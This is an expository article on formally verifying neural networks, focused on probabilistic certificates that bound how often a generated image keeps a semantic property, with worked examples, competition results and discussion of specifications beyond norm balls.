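# Probabilistic certification of generative models: proving how often a semantic property holds

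## What a yes-or-no certificate says and how abstract interpretation produces one

Probabilistic certification of generative models is a branch of neural network verification, which proves statements about neural networks by mathematical analysis instead of testing them on examples. A generative model is a network that produces images, text or other data. A probabilistic certificate for such a model gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that an output has a stated property, such as that a generated face stays bald as the head turns. An older and much more common kind of certificate involves no probability and states that a property holds for every input in some set. A program that looks for one returns yes, no, or no verdict. The probabilistic methods grew out of the methods for this older kind and reuse most of their techniques.

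A certificate, whether yes-or-no or probabilistic, is a proven statement about a model's behaviour over a whole set of inputs, usually an infinite one. Testing a network on ten thousand images without finding an error only shows how it behaves on those images.

### Networks and specifications

A neural network is a function that applies simpler functions, called layers, in sequence. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and each layer turns its input list into a new one. The simplest networks alternate between two kinds of layer. An affine layer computes Wx + b, which gives weighted sums of its inputs plus constants, with weights fixed by training. An activation layer applies a non-linear function to each number separately. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones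 with zero. Each number passed between layers is the value of one neuron.

ReLUs make verification hard. Without them, the network would be a single affine function, whose largest and smallest values over a box of inputs are easy to compute. A ReLU whose input can take either sign may output zero or pass its input through unchanged, so n such ReLUs can combine in up to 2ⁿ ways.

A specification is a pair (X, Y), where X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of permitted outputs. A network f satisfies it if f maps every input in X to an output in Y. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) writes this as f[X] ⊆ Y, where f[X] is the set of all outputs that f produces from inputs in X. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) calls X the precondition and Y the postcondition. An image classifier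 computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, so Y might be the set of all score lists in which "car" has the highest score.

Most work in the field has taken X to be a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of one input. For images, the distance is usually the largest difference in any pixel value, so the ball of radius ε around a photograph contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe one benchmark with colour images of 3,072 numbers each and a radius of 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Even counting only images that use those 256 levels, such a ball can contain 3³⁰⁷² images, too many to test one by one. A certificate for the ball proves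 that no such invisible change to this photograph alters the label. It does not cover other photographs, including those of the same object from another side.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to determine whether f[X] ⊆ Y. It can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or "unknown". A sound verifier never gives a wrong verdict, and a complete one always reaches a verdict.

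A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, but completeness can require a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues note that checking robustness is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, so every known exact method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. For arbitrary networks and properties, no algorithm can always decide whether the property holds. Practical tools therefore give up completeness, or keep it in principle and stop at a time limit.

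### Computing with sets

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for ordinary computer programs, is a general way to build sound verifiers. It runs a program on simple sets instead of single values, and each set contains every value the program could have at that point. For a network, the analysis starts with a set A₀ that contains X. For each layer Lᵢ, it then computes a set Aᵢ₊₁ that contains everything Lᵢ can produce from Aᵢ. If the final set lies inside Y, the specification holds, because the final set contains every output the network can produce from X. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, because the part outside Y may consist entirely of points that no input in X produces.

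The simplest sets are boxes, which record a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and nothing else. Interval arithmetic supplies the rules:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d];
- multiplying [a, b] by a negative number multiplies both ends and swaps them;
- ReLU turns [a, b] into [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

Each rule takes a handful of operations, so the analysis costs little more than running the network.

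A network with one input shows what boxes lose. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

One of the two ReLUs is always zero and the other equals |x|, so y = |x| and the true range of y is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic computes bounds layer by layer. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1], and their sum y lies in [0, 2]. The analysis therefore fails to prove the specification "y is at most 1.5", even though it is true.

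The error comes from ignoring how the neurons depend on each other. Reaching 2 would require h₁ and h₂ both to equal 1, which would require x = 1 and x = −1 at once. The box [0, 1] × [0, 1] includes that impossible pair because it bounds each neuron separately. Mirman and colleagues describe interval arithmetic as fast but imprecise.

One remedy is to split the input. On [−1, 0] the first ReLU is constantly zero, so intervals give y in [0, 1]. On [0, 1] the other ReLU is zero, and the bound is the same. Together, these two quick runs prove a bound for the whole input range that a single run could not. Complete verifiers build on this idea, which is called branch and bound. Halving every dimension of a 3,072-number image would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, far too many to check, so the better tools choose their splits carefully and often split on the sign of a neuron instead of on the input.

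The other remedy is to use a richer kind of set. A zonotope represents each neuron's value as a central value plus multiples of shared noise terms that range over [−1, 1]. Linear bounds keep each neuron's value between two linear functions of earlier neurons. Both methods preserve part of the relationship between neurons computed from the same input. Like boxes, both describe convex sets, which contain the whole line segment between any two of their points.

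In the example, linear bounds are enough to prove, without splitting, the claim that could not be proved with intervals. On [−1, 1], the line (x + 1)/2 lies on or above ReLU(x), and (1 − x)/2 lies on or above ReLU(−x). Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1.

A relaxation replaces an exact set with a larger, simpler one, and a convex relaxation uses a convex set. In the same example, the pairs (h₁, h₂) that can occur form an L shape, made up of the two edges of the unit square that meet at (0, 0). The smallest convex set containing the L is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This triangle is enough to prove that the sum never exceeds 1. But it also contains (0.5, 0.5), which no input produces, so no convex relaxation of these pairs can prove that at least one of the two neurons is zero for every input. This loss of precision is often tolerable for classifiers and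 small norm balls, but for image generators it often makes certification fail.

### What sound verifiers can handle

The annual competition gives the best evidence of how large a network verification tools can handle. In July 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, according to Ladner and colleagues. It proved all 18 problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Those problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel.

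Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, though. On two small vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, the same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties within the time limit. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than a plain ReLU network, and the benchmark excludes cases that a basic linear-bound method could prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark also excludes most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to catch.

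A verification method can be sound on paper while the software that implements it gives wrong answers. The 2026 competition counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. Many proofs also assume exact real numbers, but the running network rounds to finite precision, so a proof may not cover what the network computes.

Some work on larger language models gives up soundness more openly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope construction to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and widens the result by a safety factor. With a factor of 2.0, sampling found no violations in 450 cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good evidence for the factor, but it doesn't prove that the widened result is sound.

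### Generative models

An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder turns a latent code into an image. The latent space is the set of all such codes. A variational autoencoder trains an encoder and a decoder together so that decoding an image's code approximately reproduces the image, and so that the codes roughly follow a simple distribution that can be sampled to get new codes. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator, which serves as the decoder, against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Both models generate images by decoding randomly drawn codes, so the distribution over codes determines a distribution over images.

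A verifier can treat a decoder like any other sequence of layers. X can be a set of codes, and a second network attached to the decoder can evaluate the images. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses this setup with GANs of 500,000 to 68 million parameters, which generate the view from a car with another vehicle at a requested distance. The input has only five numbers: the distance and four that control the surroundings. The discriminator estimates the distance from the generated image, and the specification requires that estimate to stay close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, 8 with a proof and 12 with a counterexample. The proofs apply to the discriminator's estimate, which may differ from the distance a person would see.

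A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In autoregressive generation, one token is drawn from these probabilities and appended to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A response t₁, t₂, …, tₙ to a prompt p therefore has probability

P(t₁ | p) · P(t₂ | p, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

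and the model as a whole defines a distribution over token sequences. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of length ten.

### What the verdict leaves out

The small network above also shows the weakness of a yes-or-no answer. Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere in [−1, 1], an assumption the yes-or-no certificate does not require, and consider three claims about y = |x|.

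| Claim | Share of inputs on which it fails | Complete verifier | Interval arithmetic, no splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 1.5 | none | proved | not proved |
| y ≤ 0.999999 | one in a million | counterexample | not proved |
| y ≤ 0.5 | one half | counterexample | not proved |

A complete verifier gives the same answer for the last two claims, and might return the same counterexample, x = 1, for both. Yet a manufacturer could reasonably accept a component that fails once in a million uses and reject one that fails half the time. The incomplete analysis is even less informative, because it can return "not proved" both for a claim that always holds and for one that fails on half of all inputs.

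This is normal for generative models. A decoder that generates thousands of good faces will usually also generate a bad one from some part of its latent space. A language model ordinarily gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens, every possible sentence is a possible response. The claim that the model never produces a certain insult is then false, but we can still try to prove lower and upper bounds on the insult's probability.

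## What a quantitative certificate measures

A yes-or-no certificate settles whether a property ever fails, and a quantitative certificate bounds how often it holds. Its central statement is

Pr[f(x) ∈ D] ∈ [l, u], with x drawn from μ.

Here f is a network, or a chain of networks such as a decoder followed by a property detector, which decides whether an image has the property. D is the set of outputs that count as having the property, and corresponds to Y in a yes-or-no specification. The input distribution μ specifies how likely each input is. In an example from Mirman and colleagues, f is a decoder, μ is the uniform distribution on the line segment between two latent codes, D is the set of images in which a classifier detects some attribute, and [l, u] is [0.95, 1]. The statement then means that the classifier detects the attribute in at least 95% of the images decoded from the segment.

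The quantity between the brackets is the property probability, p. Once f, μ and D are fixed, p is a single number, though usually an unknown one. The randomness comes from the choice of x, so the network itself can be deterministic. The probability bounds l and u enclose p, and their width is u − l. The proof shows that p lies between the bounds, but not that it is more likely to be near the middle.

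The small network y = |x| shows how such bounds can arise. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1] and let the property be y ≤ 0.6. Since |x| is uniform on [0, 1], p is exactly 0.6. A verifier can bound p without this calculation by cutting the input range into eight equal pieces, each with probability 1/8, and running interval arithmetic on each one. The four pieces between −0.5 and 0.5 satisfy the property throughout. The two outermost pieces violate it throughout, because y is at least 0.75 there. The other two contain inputs of both kinds. So l = 4/8 = 0.5 and u = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The difference of 0.25 is the unresolved mass, the total probability of the pieces that the verifier could not classify as satisfying or violating the property. With 32 equal pieces, the bounds tighten to [0.5625, 0.625].

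*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same accounting to networks whose inputs carry Gaussian noise. When the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is easy to compute as the product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities. The program repeatedly takes the undecided box with the most probability, cuts it up and checks the parts with linear bounds, until the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen threshold. Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so the search starts from a finite box that holds, for example, more than 99.999% of the probability. Whatever lies outside counts as neither safe nor unsafe and stays in the gap between l and u. The program uses random samples to decide where to cut, but a misleading sample only wastes time, because the linear bounds still have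 to prove each part safe or unsafe, so l and u are deterministic bounds.

### Reading the bounds

Suppose a user needs the property to hold with probability at least 0.9.

| Bounds | Width | Share of inputs on which the property fails | Is p at least 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1 | anything from none to all | undecided |
| [0.95, 1] | 0.05 | at most 5%, possibly none | yes |
| [0.83522, 0.83528] | 0.00006 | between 16.472% and 16.478% | no |

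The bounds [0, 1] hold for every network and every distribution, so they are equivalent to a result of "unknown". Mirman and colleagues record them whenever an analysis runs out of memory or exceeds 60 seconds. In [0.95, 1], only the lower bound is informative, and a network that never fails would also satisfy both bounds. The third pair comes from a test of whether a detector still outputs "no beard" after a moustache is added to a generated face. Because u is below 1, these bounds also prove that failing inputs exist, without producing one.

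More computation may narrow the width, which describes the analysis, but it doesn't change p, which describes the model. In the table, only the narrowest bounds prove that the model misses the user's requirement of 0.9, so a width of 0.00006 is not evidence that the model is good.

A yes-or-no proof that every input in X has the property gives bounds of [1, 1], since p = 1 for every distribution on X. A single counterexample on its own leaves the bounds at [0, 1], because the failing input may have probability zero.

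A certificate with l = 1 does not guarantee that the property holds for all inputs, for two reasons. First, the distribution may give no probability to some of the inputs that matter. For example, a certificate for the path between two latent codes covers nothing off the path. Second, each individual input has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so the property can fail at single inputs and still have probability 1. In the small network, y < 1 has probability 1 even though it fails at x = 1 and x = −1.

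For a continuous f, which includes every ReLU network, such isolated exceptions occur only when D leaves out its boundary. If D includes its boundary, all inputs close enough to a failing one also fail, and together they have positive probability wherever μ spreads its mass. The condition "strictly less than 1" leaves out the boundary, as does the rule in Mirman and colleagues' experiments that an attribute counts as present only if the detector's score is strictly positive. These exceptions are mostly a technicality, but inputs that μ never produces are a practical problem because a deployed system may well receive them.

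### Margins, confidence levels and averages

The property probability p does not depend on how far a passing input's score is from the threshold, a distance called the margin. If a detector counts a head as bald whenever its score is above zero, scores of 0.01 and 10 contribute equally to p. A model can have p = 1 with tiny margins everywhere, while another has p = 0.5 with large margins on the half that passes. The percentage a classifier attaches to a single answer, such as "bald, 97%", also describes only one image and does not measure how often the answer would stay the same.

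Much of the literature on robustness concerns the worst case. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the network's answer changes. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists three common questions about adversarial examples: whether a norm ball contains one, how large the ball can grow before it does, and which one in the ball causes the largest error. The property probability instead measures how likely a random point in the ball is to be an adversarial example.

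A certificate can cover a larger radius of noise if the required probability is lower. *PROVEN* (2018) fixes the required probability and finds the largest radius it can certify. For a two-layer network that reads handwritten digits, the radius was 0.02105 when the label had to stay the same under every perturbation and 0.02796 when it had to stay the same with probability 99.99%. That first relaxation produced most of the gain, since lowering the requirement to 5% only raised the radius to 0.02936.

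*PROVEN* calls these percentages "confidence", which is easy to confuse with the confidence level of a statistical test. Suppose an engineer runs a thousand random inputs through a network and concludes, with 99% confidence, that p is at least 0.95. The 0.95 refers to inputs, while the 99% means that if many engineers repeated the whole experiment, at least 99% of them would get a true lower bound. Limits obtained this way are statistical bounds. Taking more samples can raise the confidence but does not change p, and an engineer can be 99.99% confident that p is below 0.1. Deterministic bounds need no confidence level, so in Mirman and colleagues' comparison, the sampling method has a confidence level of 99.99% and their own analysis has none.

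An average over many certificates can hide complete failures. If the average is 0.99 over 100 pairs of images, every pair could have p = 0.99, or 99 pairs could have p = 1 and one could have p = 0. The average still limits the number of bad pairs. At most ten can have p ≤ 0.9, because the values of 1 − p sum to 1 and each such pair contributes at least 0.1.

Mirman and colleagues average 4,000 probabilities, one for each combination of 100 pairs of celebrity photographs and 40 attributes, and bound the average within an interval of width 0.002. The average is the probability that the property holds when we pick a pair and an attribute at random, then a random point on the path between the pair. If one attribute failed along the whole path for one pair, the average would fall by only 0.00025, about an eighth of the interval's width, so someone who cares about a particular face needs the certificate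 for that face.

### Guarantees for every conditioning input

Many generative models take two inputs. Someone supplies a conditioning input x, such as a sentence to translate, and the model draws a latent variable z at random. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, treat the two differently. They require that

Pr[c·f(x, z) + d ≥ 0] ≤ ε for every x in X,

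where the probability is over z alone, and c and d are constants chosen so that c·f(x, z) + d ≥ 0 describes a violation. The property must hold with probability at least 1 − ε whichever x the user supplies. Averaging over x as well would give a weaker guarantee, since one conditioning input in a hundred could then fail on every single draw while the average stayed at 0.99.

Dvijotham and colleagues do not require the property to hold for every z, because that is usually impossible. A Gaussian latent variable can take arbitrarily extreme values, though it very rarely does, and these can make the decoder produce garbage.

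The order of "for every x" and "with high probability over z" matters. Suppose x and z both range over [0, 1], z is uniform, and the output is bad whenever z is within 0.005 of x. For every x, the probability of a bad output is at most 1%. But every z gives a bad output for some x, so the guarantee gives no protection against a user who learns z before choosing x.

The proof method picks a box for z and counts every z outside it as a failure. For z inside the box, it constructs a linear function G(z) that is at least c·f(x, z) + d for every x in X. A violation inside the box is then possible only where G(z) ≥ 0, and a standard formula gives the probability that G(z) ≥ 0 for a Gaussian z. Adding the probability that z falls outside the box gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Gradient descent adjusts the box and the free parameters of G to minimize this bound.

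Since G does not depend on x, the argument proves more than the stated requirement. A single draw of z works for all x in X at once, except with probability no larger than that sum. This rules out cases like the one above.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on a neural process, a network that predicts an unknown function from a few of its known values. They trained it on cumulative distribution functions, which never decrease and always lie between 0 and 1. For input intervals of width 0.02, they computed an upper and a lower limit on the prediction, each of which holds with probability at least 99%. Both limits rose as the input increased, as they should for such functions, although this does not prove that each curve rises. The decoder was small, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The method gives only an upper bound, ε, on the violation probability, so in the notation used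 here its certificates always have the form [1 − ε, 1].

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, give a general formulation that covers randomness in a network's inputs, in its weights, and in which neurons switch off.

### Probabilities over pairs of inputs

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, define probabilistic robustness through pairs of inputs. They draw x and x′ independently from a distribution μ and require

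Pr[‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k·‖x′ − x‖ given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ] ≥ 1 − ε.

If two random inputs are within δ of each other, then with probability at least 1 − ε their outputs differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs. A function that obeys this limit for every pair of inputs is called k-Lipschitz.

They object that the usual norm-ball certificate is too strong, because it forbids failures on inputs that would hardly ever occur, and also too weak, because it covers only the neighbourhoods of the inputs that somebody chose to check. Requiring robustness around every possible input would fix the coverage but forbid even more of these improbable failures.

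The definition fits the central statement if we treat a pair as one input. We apply f to each member of the pair, and D is the set of output pairs that respect the limit. Requiring the two inputs to be close makes good bounds much harder to get, because two independent photographs are almost never close to each other. If only one pair in a million is close, an unresolved mass of one in a million may contain every close pair, and the bounds on the conditional probability can be [0, 1].

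The algorithm proposed in 2019 uses abstract interpretation to find regions that contain every violating pair, then estimates by sampling how much of each region violates the limit. *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, by Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, replaces the sampling with a sound calculation and uses a generative model as the input distribution, so the inputs to f are decoded from Gaussian codes. For each box of codes, the method encloses the decoder's outputs in another box and bounds how steeply f can change there. If that bound is at most k, the probability of the box of codes counts towards the lower bound.

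With ε = 0 and no limit on the distance, the definition becomes the ordinary k-Lipschitz property, subject to the reservation about l = 1. The result covers images that the decoder can produce, which are usually a small fraction of all possible images.

Most of the studies Zhao surveys instead use a local version, in which x is fixed and x′ is a random perturbation of it. "Probabilistic robustness" can therefore mean a probability over pairs or over perturbations of one image, and a figure for one cannot be used as a figure for the other.

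### The same model under two distributions

Suppose a latent coordinate a, between 0 and 1, sets the angle of a generated head to a², where 0 is a frontal view and 1 is a full profile. The detector fails when the angle exceeds 0.81, which happens when a exceeds 0.9. It therefore fails on 10% of the images if a is uniform on [0, 1], but on 19% if the angle is uniform instead.

Both figures are exact and describe the same decoder, detector and set of failing images. They differ because small angles are more likely when *a* is uniform, with half of all draws giving an angle below 0.25. A yes-or-no certificate would be the same in both cases, since the set of possible images is the same.

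The true failure rate depends on where the faces come from. It is 10% if the system generates them by drawing a uniformly, and 19% if a camera sees heads at all angles equally often. A latent coordinate has no natural scale, because training determines how quickly the picture changes along it. If the angle were a¹⁰ instead of a², drawing a uniformly would give a failure rate of only about 2%.

A certificate for one distribution can also bound the failure probability under another. If the new distribution makes no set of inputs more than c times as likely as the old one did, the failure probability grows by a factor of at most c. When the distribution changes from a uniform a to a uniform angle, the smallest valid c is 2, so a failure probability of 10% becomes at most 20%, close to the actual 19%. The bound is of little use when the new distribution concentrates on inputs that were rare before,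 because c is then very large.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the distribution of perturbations is rarely known in practice, and that the usual Gaussian and uniform choices are only illustrative. It proposes taking the lowest property probability over a set of admissible distributions. This minimum is at most the probability under any one distribution in the set and at least the worst-case robustness, which is 1 if no failing perturbation exists and 0 if one does. If the set includes distributions that put all their weight on a single point, the minimum equals the worst-case robustness. In the head example it would be 0, since one of the admissible distributions always picks a full profile.

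The method is useful only if there is a reason to restrict the set. The figures Wang and colleagues compute are also estimates rather than certificates, because their program searches a limited family of distributions and may miss the worst one.

### Attackers who choose the input

An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them from μ. A high property probability may therefore offer no protection against an attacker who can search for and find failures, even those with a probability of one in a billion.

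A detector that almost never fails under random changes can still be easy to attack. A deliberately crude example adds up the changes to the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image, each of which may move by at most ε in either direction, and fails when the sum exceeds a tenth of its largest possible value. If the changes are independent and uniform over that range, they mostly cancel, and the probability of failure is below 10⁻²⁰. But an attacker who knows the rule can make the detector fail by raising every number by slightly more than ε/10.

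Trained networks show a similar gap. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which training on randomly perturbed images improved probabilistic robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero.

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, call probabilistic guarantees "less desirable" in security-critical tasks such as autonomous driving. They are specifically criticising randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's answer with an average over many noisy copies of the input and certifies a safe radius for the averaged version. Such a certificate has a small probability of being wrong. They use a separate name, quantitative certification, for proven bounds on the share of altered images that keep their label, and their own system, GCERT, supports it. However reliable those bounds are, an attacker may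 still find an input that fails, because a bound on the share of inputs does not rule out a single bad one.

When an attacker controls the whole input, I see nothing in the definition that avoids this problem, and a worst-case certificate is the right choice.

Many failures, however, occur when heads turn, light changes or sensors pick up noise, without an attacker searching for the worst combination. Zhao therefore assigns worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to reliability, where the aim is to keep risk below an acceptable level rather than eliminate it. Engineers already state requirements in this form, such as the probability of failure per demand for a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system. A certified bound on a network's failure rate can help calculate such a probability, provided that μ resembles the conditions of use.

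The operator of a generative model often controls the randomness. If a server draws the latent code z with its own random number generator, μ is known exactly and an outsider cannot choose z. The guarantee of Dvijotham and colleagues suits this arrangement because it holds for every x an attacker might supply and is probabilistic only over z. Repeated attempts weaken this protection. If each draw fails with probability 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent requests has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

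The universal claim is also false for many models, and a worst-case verifier can then only confirm that it is false. The "no beard" verdict does not hold everywhere on the moustache path, but a user may still want to know that it holds on about 83.5% of the path rather than 2%.

Probability bounds can also rank models that all fail somewhere. If one model has bounds of [0.90, 0.93] and another has [0.94, 0.97], the second is provably better under the chosen distribution. Overlapping bounds would not determine the order. Mirman and colleagues compared four autoencoders on a turning head in this way, with bounds less than 3 × 10⁻⁶ wide. But each autoencoder has its own latent space, so drawing uniformly along the path may produce a different mix of head angles in each. Two decoders whose images fail at exactly the same angles could score 0.90 and 0.81, as in the head example, only because the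 head turns at different rates along their paths.

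## How a semantic property is specified beyond norm balls

Certifying that a generated face keeps its attributes as the head turns requires definitions of "the head turns" and "keeps its attributes" that a verifier can process. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that VNN-LIB, the usual query language for verifiers, expresses properties only as logical conditions on the numbers that enter and leave a network. Researchers therefore build the meaning into the network itself. On the input side, they replace the norm ball with a formula or a generative model whose parameters control a visible change. On the output side, they attach a property detector and express the property as a condition on its score.

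### What norm balls miss

If the left half of a grey-scale image is black (0) and the right half is white (1), shifting the image one pixel to the right turns one column of pixels from white to black. A person would barely notice the shift, but each pixel in that column changes by 1, the largest change possible. A typical norm ball allows each pixel to change by at most 8/255, about 0.03.

A ball that includes the shifted picture needs a radius of 1, and such a ball contains every possible image. Even a radius of 0.5 is too large. A uniformly grey image lies within 0.5 of every other image, so it is in both the ball around a photograph of a cat and the ball around a photograph of a truck. No classifier can therefore output "cat" throughout the first ball and "truck" throughout the second.

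Adding up squared differences over the whole image doesn't solve the problem. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, the one-pixel shift has a length of √32, or about 5.7. Noise that changes every pixel by 0.18 has about the same length but is far more visible.

Changes in lighting also fall outside the usual norm balls. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) found in *TSS* that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an image classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to about 20% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

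### Changes described by a formula

Rotation, blur and brightness changes have explicit formulas. The function φ(x, α) gives the image x after a change of size α, such as a rotation by α degrees. The specification requires the label to stay the same for every α in a chosen range. The transformed images form a one-dimensional set, however many pixels the image has.

The set is a curve, though, and simple sets such as boxes fit curves badly. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a four-pixel image that has values 0 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.4 and 0.8 in the bottom row. Over four 90-degree rotations, each pixel takes all four values. The smallest box around the rotated images therefore allows every pixel to be anything from 0 to 0.8, which includes an entirely black image.

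TSS, the system of Li, Weber and colleagues, adapts randomised smoothing instead of enclosing the curve in a box. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. To certify against blur, for instance, TSS blurs the copies by random amounts rather than adding noise to their pixels.

This works most directly for what they call resolvable transformations. Applying such a transformation twice is the same as applying it once with a different parameter:

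φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ), where γ depends on α and β.

For Gaussian blur, where α and β are squared blur widths, γ is α + β. Changing brightness by b and contrast by k turns x into eᵏ(x + b). Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) is equivalent to a single change with contrast k₁ + k₂ and brightness b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂, so this transformation is also resolvable, although the brightness parameters do not simply add.

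Suppose an attacker blurs an image by α, and the classifier then blurs copies of it by random amounts β. The copies are the same as if the classifier had blurred the original by α + β, so the attack only shifts the distribution of the total blur. A standard result from hypothesis testing limits how much this shift can change the vote, so the leading class still wins if its majority was large enough.

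Rotation is not resolvable, because turning a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30 degrees once. Each turn recomputes the pixels by averaging their neighbours. Li and colleagues call such transformations differentially resolvable because a picture turned by one angle equals the picture turned by a nearby angle plus a small difference image, and adding a difference image is resolvable.

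TSS chooses many angles in the range and certifies an ℓ2 norm ball around the image rotated by each one. It then computes an upper limit M on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest chosen one. If every ball has a radius above M, the balls cover every rotated image in the range. M is deterministic, but the radii are estimated from random samples, so each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

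The table gives the share of 500 test images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly and TSS certified. The range of the change is in brackets.

| Change | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 98.2% (±50%) | 87.0% (±40%) | 70.0% (±40%) |
| Shift | 99.6% (8 pixels) | 80.8% (20 pixels) | 50.0% (100 pixels) |
| Rotation | 97.4% (±50°) | 63.6% (±30°) | 30.4% (±30°) |
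| Scaling | 97.2% (±30%) | 58.8% (±30%) | 26.4% (±30%) |

DeepG, an earlier tool that encloses the rotated images between linear bounds, certified 10.6% for rotation on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figure for rotation is less impressive than it looks, because smoothing provided a proof but hardly any extra robustness. Under the strongest rotation attacks that Li and colleagues tried, the TSS classifier labelled 37.8% of the images correctly, and an ordinary classifier labelled 37.0%. The gap was small partly because smoothing lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Certification took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

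A formula can only rearrange or recolour what is already in the picture, so it cannot reproduce a head turn that brings a hidden ear into view.

### Changes learned from data

A decoder can supply the missing ear, because it has learned from many other faces what ears look like. If two photographs show the same head at different angles and have latent codes z₀ and z₁, the codes

z₀ + t(z₁ − z₀), with t between 0 and 1,

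are a candidate definition of "the head turns". An attribute vector gives a similar definition from a single photograph. A common way to compute one is to average the codes of faces with a moustache and subtract the average code of faces without one. Adding this vector to a face's code tends to add a moustache. Either way, the specification is a straight segment in latent space, the kind of input for which GenProve, the verifier of Mirman and colleagues, computes its bounds.

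But a straight line between two codes may introduce unintended changes. Yuan and colleagues point out that the faces between two head orientations may also change gender, and that the path from a picture to its copy turned by 30 degrees may pass through a picture turned by 90. The first method also needs a photograph of the end state, so certifying that a classifier recognises a dog as it stands up would require pictures of that dog both lying and standing.

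Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the change itself from pairs of pictures, each consisting of an original x and an altered version of it, such as the same scene under different light. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder g receives the original picture as well as a latent code z. Since the decoder already has the picture, the code only has to describe the alteration. The set of altered pictures is then

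S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

This is again a norm ball, but in the space of alterations, where every direction is meant to correspond to a plausible one.

Wong and Kolter want such a set to contain a close approximation of every real altered picture, and they want real alterations to be likely under random draws of z. They prove that both follow if training brings the autoencoder's loss close enough to its theoretical minimum, but note that real autoencoders may never get that close, so they also measure the error. For CIFAR-10 pictures with 12 kinds of corruption, including fog and blur, the closest picture in the set differed from the real corrupted one by 0.005 on average. If this distance is mean squared error, which they give as an example, a typical pixel is off by about 0.07, more than twice the 8/255 radius of a typical norm ball. A certificate for S(x) then covers a picture close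 to the real foggy one, but may not cover the real one itself.

The learned set is still useful for finding and repairing a classifier's weaknesses. When Wong and Kolter searched the latent ball of radius 3.9 for the worst corruption, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 17.8%. A classifier trained on such worst cases was still 66.1% accurate. These figures come from attacks, not proofs, but the same latent ball can also serve as the input set for a certificate.

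### When a latent direction changes only one thing

GCERT, the system of Yuan and colleagues, starts from a picture's latent code z and moves it in a chosen direction s, giving pictures G(z + t·s). The changes it covers include rotations, weather effects, artistic styles, and details such as closed eyes or a larger nose. Two conditions are supposed to make the segment a faithful specification. Independence requires that moving along s changes only the intended feature. Continuity requires that

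d(z, z′)/C ≤ D(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C·d(z, z′)

for some constant C, where d is the distance between two codes and D is the difference in meaning between the two pictures. The right-hand inequality rules out sudden jumps. The left-hand one prevents different codes from producing the same picture.

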